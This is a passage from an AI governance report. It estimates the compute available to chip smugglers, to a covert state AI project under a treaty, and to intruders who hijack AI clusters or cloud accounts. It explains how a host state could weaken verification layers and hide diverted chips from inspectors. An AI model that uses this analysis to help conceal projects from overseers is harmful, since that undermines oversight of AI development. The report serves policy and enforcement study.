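The first is Operation Gatekeeper, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported or tried to export goods worth at least $160 million. Prosecutors also charged two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty.

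A larger case followed in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, three men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, allegedly intending to send many of them to China. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of these servers reached China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the server maker Super Micro Computer, which is not a defendant.

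Prosecutors brought the third case in autumn 2026 against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small Californian firm. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that they accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers.

| | Gatekeeper | Super Micro case | Earthmade case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | At least $160 million, exported or attempted | About $2.5 billion bought, of which at least $510 million diverted | More than $300 million |
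| Chips | 3,872 H100s and 3,160 H200s | H100, H200 and B200 types, number not stated | A100 and H100 types, number not stated |
| People charged | Three, and one company | Three | One |
| Period | October 2024 to May 2025 | About October 2023 to December 2025 | 2023 to at least mid-August 2026 |
| How it came to light | A detained shipment, then a tip | Not stated with the charges | Not stated with the charges |
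| Proven so far | Guilty pleas by Hsu and his company | Guilty plea by one defendant | Nothing |

Gatekeeper's chip count comes from court documents cited in Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). The dates given for Gatekeeper cover only Hsu's part. The U.S. Department of Justice's (2025) complaint against Yuan alleges a conspiracy beginning in November 2023, almost a year before Hsu's first purchase.

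Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in the Super Micro case, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea confirms that a scheme existed, but it does not establish Liaw's role or that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China.

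The discovery of the Gatekeeper ring is the best-documented part of any of the cases. The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed it from court papers. In February 2025 agents of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta. Hsu changed his arrangements and carried on. In May the agents received a tip about chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and one visited undercover two days later. The agents then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and wired a $1 million ransom to an account the government controlled.

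A single tip therefore did what the first detention had not. This fits Rahman's high rating for whistleblower programmes against non-state evaders. The informant had no prospect of a reward. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that they acted "out of the goodness of their heart".

Inspections were less effective in the Super Micro case. The manufacturer audited the Southeast Asian company's stock in August 2025, and a Commerce Department officer inspected it in December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out to deceive both, and that the real servers had already gone to China by the time of the audit.

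### Money, contacts and false paperwork

The charges in the three cases cover breaches of export law, smuggling, money laundering, fraud against the government and obstruction. None involves breaking into a computer, and the published accounts describe no step that would have required exploiting a flaw in software or hardware. The defendants bought chips from ordinary suppliers and lied about who would use them.

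Hsu bought from Lenovo, one of the world's largest computer makers, and The Wire China found no sign in the court documents that Lenovo knew of the scheme. The buyers in China supplied the money, and Hao Global received more than $50 million that originated there. Gong is a former IBM engineer, but his business provides computer services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke bars, and his alleged job in the ring was to organise warehouse workers.

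Liaw sat on the manufacturer's board and ran business development. Prosecutors say he used that position, with a colleague in the Taiwan office, to steer orders through the company's own approval process. RAND's scale would count him as an insider at OC3, though his access was to a supply of servers and RAND had in mind an employee with access to a model's weights.

### From dollars to H100-equivalents

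Gatekeeper is the easiest case to convert to H100-equivalents. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, so the 7,032 chips count as 7,032 H100-equivalents. Hsu agreed to pay Lenovo about $22,900 per chip, close to the $25,000 that Rahman assumes for a chip without its server. The Chinese buyers may have paid him a different price.

Hsu may not have received all the chips he ordered, however. He paid for $53 million of the $160.8 million of chips that he bought or tried to buy, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. That would cover roughly 2,300 chips. The Wire China traces only one delivery, the first, from purchase to Hong Kong. It contained 60 circuit boards that hold up to eight H100s each, or up to 480 chips.

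In the Earthmade case, prosecutors cite an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, with the usual eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. The true figure could differ because some of the servers held A100s, an older and slower chip.

At the same price, $510 million in the Super Micro case would buy about 14,500 H100s, and $2.5 billion would buy about 71,000. These estimates are probably low. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers, and if fewer than 1,000 servers accounted for the $510 million, each cost over $510,000. That would suggest B200s, which are a little over twice as fast as H100s. A thousand B200 servers would equal about 18,000 H100s.

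The next table assumes 90 days of training at 40 percent of top speed, as the restated scale does. It adds a smaller case for comparison, in which prosecutors charged four people in November 2025. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the four allegedly shipped at least 50 H200s and batches of H100s.

| Case | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | RAND level | Restated level, by compute alone |
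|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-person case, the 50 H200s only | 50 | 1.5 × 10²³ | OC1 | E2 |
| Gatekeeper, first delivery | 480 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | OC1 | E3 |
| Gatekeeper, chips paid for | 2,300 | 7 × 10²⁴ | OC1 | E3 |
| Gatekeeper, all orders | 7,032 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | OC1 | E4 |
| Earthmade, as alleged | 8,500 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | OC1 | E4 |
| Super Micro, spring 2025 | 14,500 to 18,000 | 4.5 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ | OC3 | E4 |
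| Super Micro, all purchases | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | OC3 | E5 |

RAND's levels hardly separate these cases. A ring that allegedly moved a few hundred chips and one that ordered 7,032 both rate as amateurs, since neither showed any ability to break into a network. The restated scale spreads the cases over four levels, in order of how much computing each could support, and those levels extend beyond the middle of the scale.

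### Where the restated scale goes wrong

The cases expose a problem with the restated scale's rule that an evader's lowest column sets the level. The scale allots tens of people to E3 and hundreds to E4. Prosecutors charged only three people in the Super Micro case, though others took part, including executives of the company that placed the orders and brokers with customers in China. The people essential to the scheme may have numbered only a dozen or two, in which case the rule would place it at E2 or E3 even though it involved enough chips for E4.

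Gatekeeper involved more people in less demanding roles. Gong allegedly directed workers through a group chat of 20 to 30 members. The larger scheme seems to have needed fewer insiders per chip, probably because Liaw's position and large standing orders replaced much of the labour.

The head counts in the restated scale combine two jobs, getting the chips and running them. The prosecutions cover only the first, which a small group can do even for thousands of chips because couriers, suppliers and airlines do most of the work without knowing they are part of a smuggling operation. Running thousands of chips for months still takes a crew. A better version of the scale would count the two groups separately and apply the lowest-column rule only to an evader who has to do both jobs.

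A smuggler can supply chips without training a model, and Hsu had no reason to train one. He sold to at least two Chinese companies, so neither necessarily received enough chips to reach the level that the table gives for his orders. The Shenzhen buyer of the first 480 chips could just pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days using those chips alone. It may also have bought from other suppliers, in which case a single prosecution would understate its capacity. The levels in the table therefore describe what a supplier could deliver, but a regulator mostly wants to know what a customer could train.

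The money column fits the Gatekeeper case better. It lists $160 million as the cost of buying the hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP run, including servers and networking. Gatekeeper's $160.8 million would have bought about twice as many bare chips as that run needs, but the buyers would still have had to pay for the other equipment. At $50,000 per installed chip, the full system would have cost about $350 million.

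### How much compute reaches China this way

Together, the three cases give a rough lower bound on the scale of chip smuggling. The total is about 30,000 H100-equivalents if it includes all the Gatekeeper orders, Earthmade's alleged shipments, and the servers that allegedly left in the spring of 2025. Including all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro purchases raises it to about 87,000, which is still less than half a percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

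The true total depends on the share of smuggling that prosecutors find, which the cases don't show. As an illustration, the next table gives the totals that different shares would imply. No agency or research group has endorsed any of the rows.

| Share of smuggled chips that these cases represent | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Half | 60,000 to 170,000 |
| One tenth | 300,000 to 870,000 |
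| One fiftieth | 1.5 million to 4.3 million |

The upper end of the last row is hard to believe, because smuggled chips would have to account for nearly all of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has not traced to an owning company. That figure is not a strict limit, since a diverted chip can still be listed under the company that bought it on paper. Shares between a tenth and a half fit better with the rest of the market and imply a total between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand chips.

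The importance of smuggling depends on how much compute China can get from other sources, such as legal imports. On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. About 45 percent of the chips in Hsu's orders were H200s. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* quotes Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who argues that the Justice Department still had to prosecute violations of the law in force at the time. Chinese regulators were meanwhile discussing limits on H200 purchases to protect domestic chipmakers.

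The size of China's domestic chip supply is in dispute. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has enough home-made chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare". Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the effect of smuggled chips, and military needs are a poor guide to what a leading AI developer needs. In December 2025, eight Democratic senators cited a statement by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that its lack of advanced American chips was the biggest obstacle to competing with American companies. A developer with that problem would have reason to want chips from any source.

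### Renting instead of smuggling

Renting chips abroad may be the easiest way for a Chinese company to get compute. The charges in these cases concern hardware that crossed a border without a licence. If the company rents time on chips that stay in another country, the rental may be lawful unless some other rule forbids it. In that case the company has nothing to evade and needs only money and a provider willing to take it as a customer.

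At $2.74 an hour, the $160.8 million in Hsu's orders would rent enough H100 time for about 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times what the chips he ordered could do in 90 days.

Buyers who paid smugglers instead of renting compute must have wanted something that renting could not give them. A chip in China can serve one project after another, and no foreign provider can cut it off or see who is using it. This would matter more to a military laboratory than to an ordinary company. The prosecutions may therefore be better evidence about customers who want possession or secrecy than about those who only want compute.

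Rental also makes smuggled chips a weaker measure of Chinese evasion. Even if a government stopped every illegal shipment, it would still have to decide what to do about customers who use the same chips remotely. Whether the chips are smuggled or rented matters less for a reporting threshold or a treaty limit, since a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts the same wherever the chips are.

### Cases that never reach a court

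Prosecutors can charge only the smugglers they find, who are unlikely to be typical. A long scheme with many shipments gives investigators more chances to detect it, so detected cases should over-represent large, persistent operations and under-represent careful ones and any that a government protects.

The known cases also had American sellers, American defendants or both. The Gatekeeper ring operated largely inside the United States. The policy analyst Lennart Heim told The Wire China that law enforcement is much more active there than in Southeast Asia, and asked how many more schemes like it there are. Some pallets in the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu, which suggests that the trade extended beyond the three people charged.

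The number of prosecutions depends on enforcement effort as well as on the amount of smuggling. CyberScoop cites Caleb Withers of CNAS, who describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as chronically short of resources and notes that a single shipment of advanced chips cost more than the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Several experienced officials have since left. If the bureau doubled its staff and found twice as many cases, smuggling would appear to have doubled even if it had not changed.

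Arrests and charges also come months or years after the alleged conduct. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, and he was arrested in October 2026. The diversions in the Super Micro case took place about ten months before the charges. Recent prosecutions therefore give little idea of whether the trade is growing now. The rules have changed in the meantime, and the Commerce Department has said it will require licences for advanced chip shipments to five more countries, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

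Selection bias is less of a problem for the finding that hacking was unnecessary. If even one ring delivered hundreds of controlled chips with money and false paperwork, those methods were enough at that scale, whatever methods undetected rings used. Hackers may still play a part in the trade, since smugglers with better technical skills might avoid getting caught.

It is harder to say whether smugglers expect severe punishment if caught. Hsu faced a maximum of ten years in prison and Yuan faces up to 20, but actual sentences may be much shorter. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese citizen to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips. One sentence is too little evidence to weigh the punishment against the gains from a trade worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but it does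 not suggest a deterrent strong enough to make up for a low chance of detection.

Obtaining smuggled chips is not enough to carry out a training run. Heim thinks it unlikely that schemes like Gatekeeper could supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that frontier development needs, though he says that research institutes and military users could do useful work with far fewer. On the most generous count, the three cases together involved 87,000 H100-equivalents, spread over several buyers and about three years. This is somewhat reassuring for regulators concerned with the frontier, but not for those enforcing a fixed threshold such as Europe's, which a few thousand chips are enough to cross.

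Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre because it provides no support or repairs for them. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, 7,032 chips would suffer roughly 300 failures in 90 days. Even if every failure destroyed a chip that the owner could not replace, the cluster would lose about 4 percent of its chips. A less experienced operator would lose more and waste time on restarts, but the lack of support from Nvidia seems likely to hinder a smuggled cluster rather than prevent it from working.

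No case has traced smuggled chips to a finished model. The closest evidence is a February 2026 Reuters report citing an unnamed senior American official, who said that DeepSeek may have trained its latest model on chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nobody has shown in court that DeepSeek did so, or how it would have obtained the chips.

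## A secret state AI project as a test of the top level

Evidence about the top of the scale has to come from models, because prosecutors can charge a smuggler but not a government that shelters a forbidden AI project on its own soil. The most detailed public model accompanies *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040.

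The scenario is a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains its main convention, which is that America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they naturally would and cheat when it benefits them. The agreement therefore has to hold even if a signatory runs a covert project, meaning a secret AI programme under state protection.

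### How many chips a state could hide

Under the plan, the two governments would first take joint control of new chips. Few firms design or make AI chips, so both governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers and could send inspectors to check. The governments would then locate the chips already in use and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Most existing chips are in very large buildings that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and the governments would find most of the others through customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and similar firms. According to the blog, the modellers expect to locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. In a summary of a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

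The model also estimates how much compute a competent Chinese effort could divert without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", if the effort began one year before the deal and the United States enforced the plan competently. With 80 percent confidence, the amount is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant compute. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. This figure does not yet allow for the chance that somebody discovers the project.

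The 98.5 percent and the diversion range measure different things. An untraced chip may belong to a bankrupt start-up, so not all of the remaining 1.5 percent is available to a covert project. Diversion within the range could also still raise strong suspicion, because the range excludes only unambiguous evidence. Washington could be fairly sure that China had hidden chips and still be unable to prove it to anyone else.

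The blog post describes China as hiding 1.5 percent of its own compute, whereas the diversion range is a share of the world's. China now has about a tenth of the world's compute. If that share held and the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, China would have 20 million. Hiding 1.5 percent of those would mean hiding 300,000, while the median estimate of 1.5 million would be 7.5 percent. A 7.5 percent gap in China's accounts would be much harder to explain as poor record-keeping than a 1.5 percent gap.

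Few of the inputs come from direct measurement.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the start of 2029 | About 200 million H100-equivalents | Projection, about ten times the present stock |
| Existing chips that governments can locate | 98.5 percent | Estimate of what governments could do with company records |
| Chips a state can divert in the year before a deal | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total | Best guess, which past smuggling can partly check |
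| Output of undeclared chip factories | Small, if inspectors know every factory | Judgement |
| Chance of discovery after the project starts | Left out of the 1.5 million | Judgement |
| New techniques that reach the project | Few, if regulators slow research everywhere | Judgement |

Current tracing falls well short of 98.5 percent. In its public count, Epoch AI links 78 percent of frontier chips to an owning company and only 15 percent to a building. Epoch AI works without the sellers' private records, which the plan would open to both governments. That access could plausibly raise the share linked to a company from 78 to 98.5 percent, but nobody has tried it.

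Past smuggling gives a partial check on the diversion estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Nearly 300,000 of these appear in indictments and investigative reporting, although courts have not tested most of the allegations. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and more than three percent of the world's current stock, so smugglers have probably moved a larger share than the model's estimate of what a government would divert.

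The comparison does not show that the model's estimate is too low, because smugglers had several years and faced an enforcement agency that was short of money. Their customers also did not have to hide the chips from inspectors in China, and many probably run them in ordinary commercial data centres, which the government would have to declare under a treaty. Still, 660,000 chips that American records place in the wrong country would be a serious problem for investigators who start from customer records.

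### A small share of a very large stock

One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese programme with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The next table compares that branch with the median and the ends of the diversion range, taking 200 million H100-equivalents as the world total. Like the restated scale, it assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their top speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
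|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (low end) | 0.1% | 6 × 10²⁶ | 15 days |
| 500,000 (scenario branch) | 0.25% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 6 days |
| 1.5 million (median) | 0.75% | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 2 days |
| 2.8 million (high end) | 1.4% | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 1 day |

Even a project at the low end of the range would pass California's threshold in about two weeks. The median project could repeat GPT-4's training run in under ten hours and would reach the level the draft treaty bans in less than half an hour. Its stock of chips is about 17 times as large as the highest count for the three smuggling prosecutions combined.

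No fixed threshold, enacted or proposed, would constrain such a project. The limit that concerns the modellers is how far the project lags behind everyone else. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, so the open developers would have 200 times as much research compute as the 500,000-chip project. Plan A deliberately keeps this ratio high by letting the declared stock of chips grow. A covert project could still benefit from leaked algorithms, but it could not gain chips that way.

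The same hidden stock of chips would be more dangerous if the declared stock were smaller. In public discussion of the plan, one critic proposed destroying chip factories and a large share of existing chips. One of the modellers replied that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A but might bring a lot in a world without a chip industry. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research. The modeller did not think it "obvious either way" how that would go.

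Plan A has a similar weakness. It relies on each side being able to destroy the other's declared chips if the agreement fails. If both sides did this, 1.5 million hidden chips could be a large share of the remaining chips.

### Why the modellers expect it to take over a decade

According to Astral Codex Ten, the modellers calculate that a project with the hidden compute would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. One reader of the scenario was baffled by this and asked why one year of work should take a covert project more than ten, especially since Plan A requires companies to publish their research. In the branch where the two countries keep racing, superintelligence arrives in 2031, a year after the pause would have begun. The covert branch seemed to the reader to reach AI at the level of top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044.

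The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress and that the hidden project has very little of it. If the last year of the race takes 100 million chips, 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the same computing, which is a much longer delay than the model gives. The modellers must therefore expect better algorithms to make up most of the difference, so the result depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

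Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. By a rough calculation, if the hidden project benefited from all of that progress, it would make up a 200-fold shortage of chips in just under five years. If regulators halved the pace, to threefold every two years, it would need almost ten. The calculation ignores growth in the declared stock and estimates only when the project could match the open developers' starting position. Still, the slower case is close to the modellers' decade, which suggests that the decade depends on regulators slowing research.

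Whether they would succeed is disputed. One critic doubted that government agencies could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, because officials would struggle to tell dangerous techniques from harmless ones and companies would profit from bending the rules. Publication was meant to help, since a company gains less from a discovery its rivals can read. But according to another commenter, a member of the team accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

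Some readers thought a single discovery could make the shortage of chips irrelevant. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a commenter asked how the model treats a rush to develop a brain-like design. The reply was that sudden improvements that work with far less compute than leading models use have been rare, and that the plan gives no reason to expect more of them. This is a fair argument from history, but a weak guarantee over a decade or more in which thousands of researchers would have ten times today's chips. As a reader noted, such a discovery would also do more damage than usual under Plan A, because the plan lets the world's compute grow while holding algorithms back.

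The same commenter raised a figure from the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a fictional company uses 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to develop its most advanced system. At 40 percent of top speed, 1.5 million H100s would supply that compute in about two years, and 500,000 in a little over six. If the figure covers all the computation the company needed, the decade looks too long for the median project, but if it leaves out years of earlier experiments, it is a poor guide to the total.

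### Six verification layers and the host state

The plan depends on inspectors who can check what the declared data centres are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers that could provide such checks. The first is security features in the chips. The next two use separate devices that inspectors attach, with network taps recording the data that passes between chips and sensors measuring physical signals such as power draw. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by other states.

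The table below adds a judgement of how far a government could weaken each layer on its own territory. This judgement is the report's own, not Baker and colleagues'.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Host state's ability to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What a declared chip has computed | Medium: the state has the chip in its possession |
| Network taps | Whether a declared cluster is training a model | Medium: the state controls access to the building |
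| Physical sensors | Whether activity fits the declared work | Medium, for the same reason |
| Whistleblowers | That a hidden project exists | High: the state can punish them and their families |
| Interviews | What staff know about a site | High: the state influences who appears and what they fear |
| Foreign intelligence | Unknown sites, purchases and communications | Lower: satellites and foreign records are beyond its reach |

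The three technical layers apply only to chips that inspectors know about, so a covert project on undeclared chips does not have to defeat them. They still help indirectly. If inspectors can account for all the work in declared data centres, the state cannot run its secret project there and has to divert hardware. In the model, diverting hardware is the hardest step to conceal.

To find the diverted hardware, inspectors depend on company records and the three human layers. The host state can weaken two of these layers, whistleblowers and interviews, more than the others. A company can offer its staff money to keep a secret and threaten to sue them, but a government can classify the project, which makes talking about it a crime, and stop employees from travelling. It can also decide which foreigners may enter an area, and it may own the electricity company that would otherwise notice an unusual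 customer. Rahman's low rating for whistleblower programmes against states reflects the same difficulty.

Territory is therefore a resource for concealment, and money can only partly substitute for it. A rich company can buy land, but it cannot turn away the police or make it illegal for neighbours to testify.

Controlling its own territory helps a state much less in hiding events that took place elsewhere. The seller of a chip, the factory that made it and the airline that carried it may all keep records in other countries. This is why the year before the deal matters so much in the model, and why a country with its own chip industry has an advantage that secrecy laws alone do not provide.

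The diversion estimate may not apply to both parties, because it describes Chinese diversion under American enforcement. If the United States ran the covert project, the records of Nvidia and the largest American cloud companies would be under its own jurisdiction. Chinese inspectors could compare these records with TSMC's production figures if Taiwan cooperated. Astral Codex Ten says that each side would know where almost all of the other's chips are, but the two countries would start from very different records.

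A government would struggle to escape these constraints by using ordinary consumer devices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world. A government could not enlist that many machines in secret.

### Far beyond RAND's top level

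An operation at RAND's OC5 level has up to $1 billion and 1,000 people. At $50,000 per installed H100, the 500,000-chip project would cost $25 billion and the median project $75 billion. If chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, those costs would roughly halve by the start of 2029. Even then, OC5's budget would pay for less than a tenth of the smaller project.

States have spent such sums before. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion today, and that the Apollo programme took 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. Epoch AI was considering a national AI project in the United States that need not be secret, so these figures indicate how much a government can spend but not whether it could hide the project. A state that diverts chips it already owns may need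 little new money, since it would mainly be giving up other uses of those chips.

The project would also involve more people than an OC5 operation. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 run, 1.5 million chips would have about 720 hardware failures a day. If each repair took a technician half a working day, 360 technicians would be needed each day. The project would also need researchers, builders, guards and people to run the power supply. Staff turnover over a decade would raise the number of people who know about the project well above the number employed at any one time.

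Electricity use would be even harder to conceal. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, the median project would draw about 1.9 gigawatts before cooling, nearly 190 times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data centre. The 500,000-chip project would draw about 625 megawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would lower both figures, but a single site would still be large enough for satellites to detect reliably.

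By these numbers, the project is at E5, the top of the restated scale. But E5 has no upper limit and includes the 71,000 H100-equivalents that a handful of people allegedly bought in the Super Micro case. The median covert project has 21 times as many. Both amounts of compute could cross every legal threshold, but only the larger one could plausibly matter in a contest between great powers. A level above E5 would need a relative boundary, such as the project's share of the compute available to open developers, because no fixed number of FLOP would stay meaningful for a decade.

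The hacking skills that define OC5 matter little for running a secret state AI project, because the state already controls the site. Foreign intelligence services have to get in, so RAND's levels would describe them better than the state they are investigating. An inspector's government might need an OC5 operation to obtain evidence strong enough to act on.

### Staying hidden for ten years

Since the 1.5 million figure leaves out later discovery, the length of the project matters as much as its size. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a year and each year were independent, a 12-year project would have a 46 percent chance of being discovered. That chance would be 72 percent at 10 percent a year and 93 percent at 20 percent a year. Anything that shortens the project, such as a leaked algorithm, therefore makes it more likely to finish undetected.

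The AI Futures Project thinks it very likely that somebody would detect a project of 500,000 chips, though it is less sure of this than of the rest of its reasoning. In its scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring have made both governments confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. The lie detectors are a forecast, and a government could refuse to let its officials be tested.

A critic who favoured dismantling the chip industry was more optimistic about ordinary spying. He put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project above 70 percent and expected other countries to bomb it. A 70 percent chance over a 12-year project works out to a little under 10 percent a year. His estimate assumed that the great powers had already destroyed their chipmaking machines, so it does not carry over directly to Plan A, where the signatories still have large legal data centres and more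 to lose from a war.

He also thought neither government would want to try, because both would be afraid of AI by then. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that each country could still gain power from an AI more capable than the agreement allowed, and so would have a reason to cheat even if it considered AI very dangerous. The model covers only how much a determined cheater could achieve, so it cannot settle how likely either government is to cheat.

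Chip failure, as well as discovery, threatens a long project. The same critic thought that most chips would break within about five years of use and asked whether the model allowed for this. The modellers' replies to him did not address the point. Meta's figures suggest that he was right to raise it. At one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, with no repairs or replacements, about 42 percent of the original chips would still work after five years and 17 percent after ten. By then, the median project would have shrunk from 1.5 million working chips to about 260,000. Many failures are repairable, so the real loss would be smaller, although old chips may also fail more often than the new ones Meta was using.

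To keep 500,000 chips running on the critic's assumption, the project would need about 100,000 replacements a year. Under the plan, inspectors would watch every known factory, so the project would need a secret one. A commenter quoted press reports that in 2025 a Chinese team completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. A secret factory would add thousands of workers, a long list of specialised suppliers and another large building for foreign intelligence services to find.

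## Hijacked computing power, where hacking skill does matter

An evader who hijacks other people's computers has to break into them, whereas smugglers buy their chips and a state with a covert project would divert chips already on its territory. The Defense Science Board's tiers and RAND's levels should therefore need the fewest changes when applied to hijacking.

Attackers who steal computing time would also get past some of the checks proposed for other evaders. The chips are legally owned and in the right building, so a registry with location checks would show nothing wrong, and a cloud provider that identifies its customers would record the victim as the user. But the owner loses money or capacity while the theft lasts, so they have a reason to look for it.

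### What intruders have held

The best-documented thefts are a series of break-ins to cloud accounts in 2026 and two campaigns against Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray has a publicly known weakness that researchers named ShadowRay. Ray's developers regard the weakness as a feature that is safe on a closed network.

| Incident | Scale | Duration | Purpose | Who noticed |
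|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ShadowRay campaign | Hundreds of clusters | September 2023 to March 2024 | Mining cryptocurrency, stealing data | Security researchers |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | Many clusters, one with over 1,000 machines | Perhaps September 2024 to at least November 2025 | Mining, stealing data, attacks on websites | Security researchers |
| Stolen cloud accounts | Bills of up to $1 million per victim | Under eight hours in one case | Reselling access to AI models | Probably the victims |

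Oligo Security, which named the weakness, found victims of the first campaign in education, biopharma and other fields. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* dates Oligo's disclosure of the campaign to 26 March 2024, nearly seven months after the oldest trace of an intruder.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report in *ShadowRay 2.0* that different intruders ran the second campaign. By then more than 200,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand, although some were decoys set up to catch attackers. The intruders were hard to dislodge. When the code-hosting site GitHub blocked their account on 17 November 2025, they opened another within two hours.

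Cloud theft that involves running AI models on someone else's account is called LLMjacking. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings from Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. One intruder made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. The stolen access supplied Jet Night, a service that sold unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month.

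### Converting the thefts to H100-equivalents

None of these researchers published a count of AI chips, so the number has to be estimated from prices. Lumelsky and Elbaz priced the large cluster in the second campaign at $3 million to $4 million a year, and an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour. If A100s accounted for the whole price, the cluster held between 85 and 150 of them. An A100 is a little under a third as fast as an H100, so that is 30 to 50 H100-equivalents.

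The true number is probably lower. The price works out to 35 to 45 cents an hour for each of the 1,000 machines, so most of them cannot have contained an A100. The intruders' programs also ran on only about 60 percent of the cluster. Even if the estimate is right, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days needs 3,250 H100s, or 65 to 110 clusters of this size all working on the same model.

The size of the first campaign is harder to estimate. Oligo put the value of the machines that might have been compromised at "almost a billion USD", and the yearly price of the most expensive type at $858,480. A billion dollars would pay for about 1,165 of those machines for a year. At the usual eight H100s each, that is about 9,300 chips, nearly three times what the run needs.

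That figure deserves little weight. Oligo did not explain its estimate, and at least one of the compromised machines held Nvidia A6000s, which are workstation chips. The figure also covers hundreds of clusters belonging to different organisations, so even on these generous assumptions each would have held between 10 and 50 H100s.

The cloud bills are easier to convert into numbers of chips, but the result is less meaningful. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour per H100, $1 million pays for 45,000 H100s for eight hours, or 170 for 90 days. But the victims were paying retail prices for answers from finished models. Someone with a stolen key to such a service can query a model but cannot use the key to train a new one from scratch.

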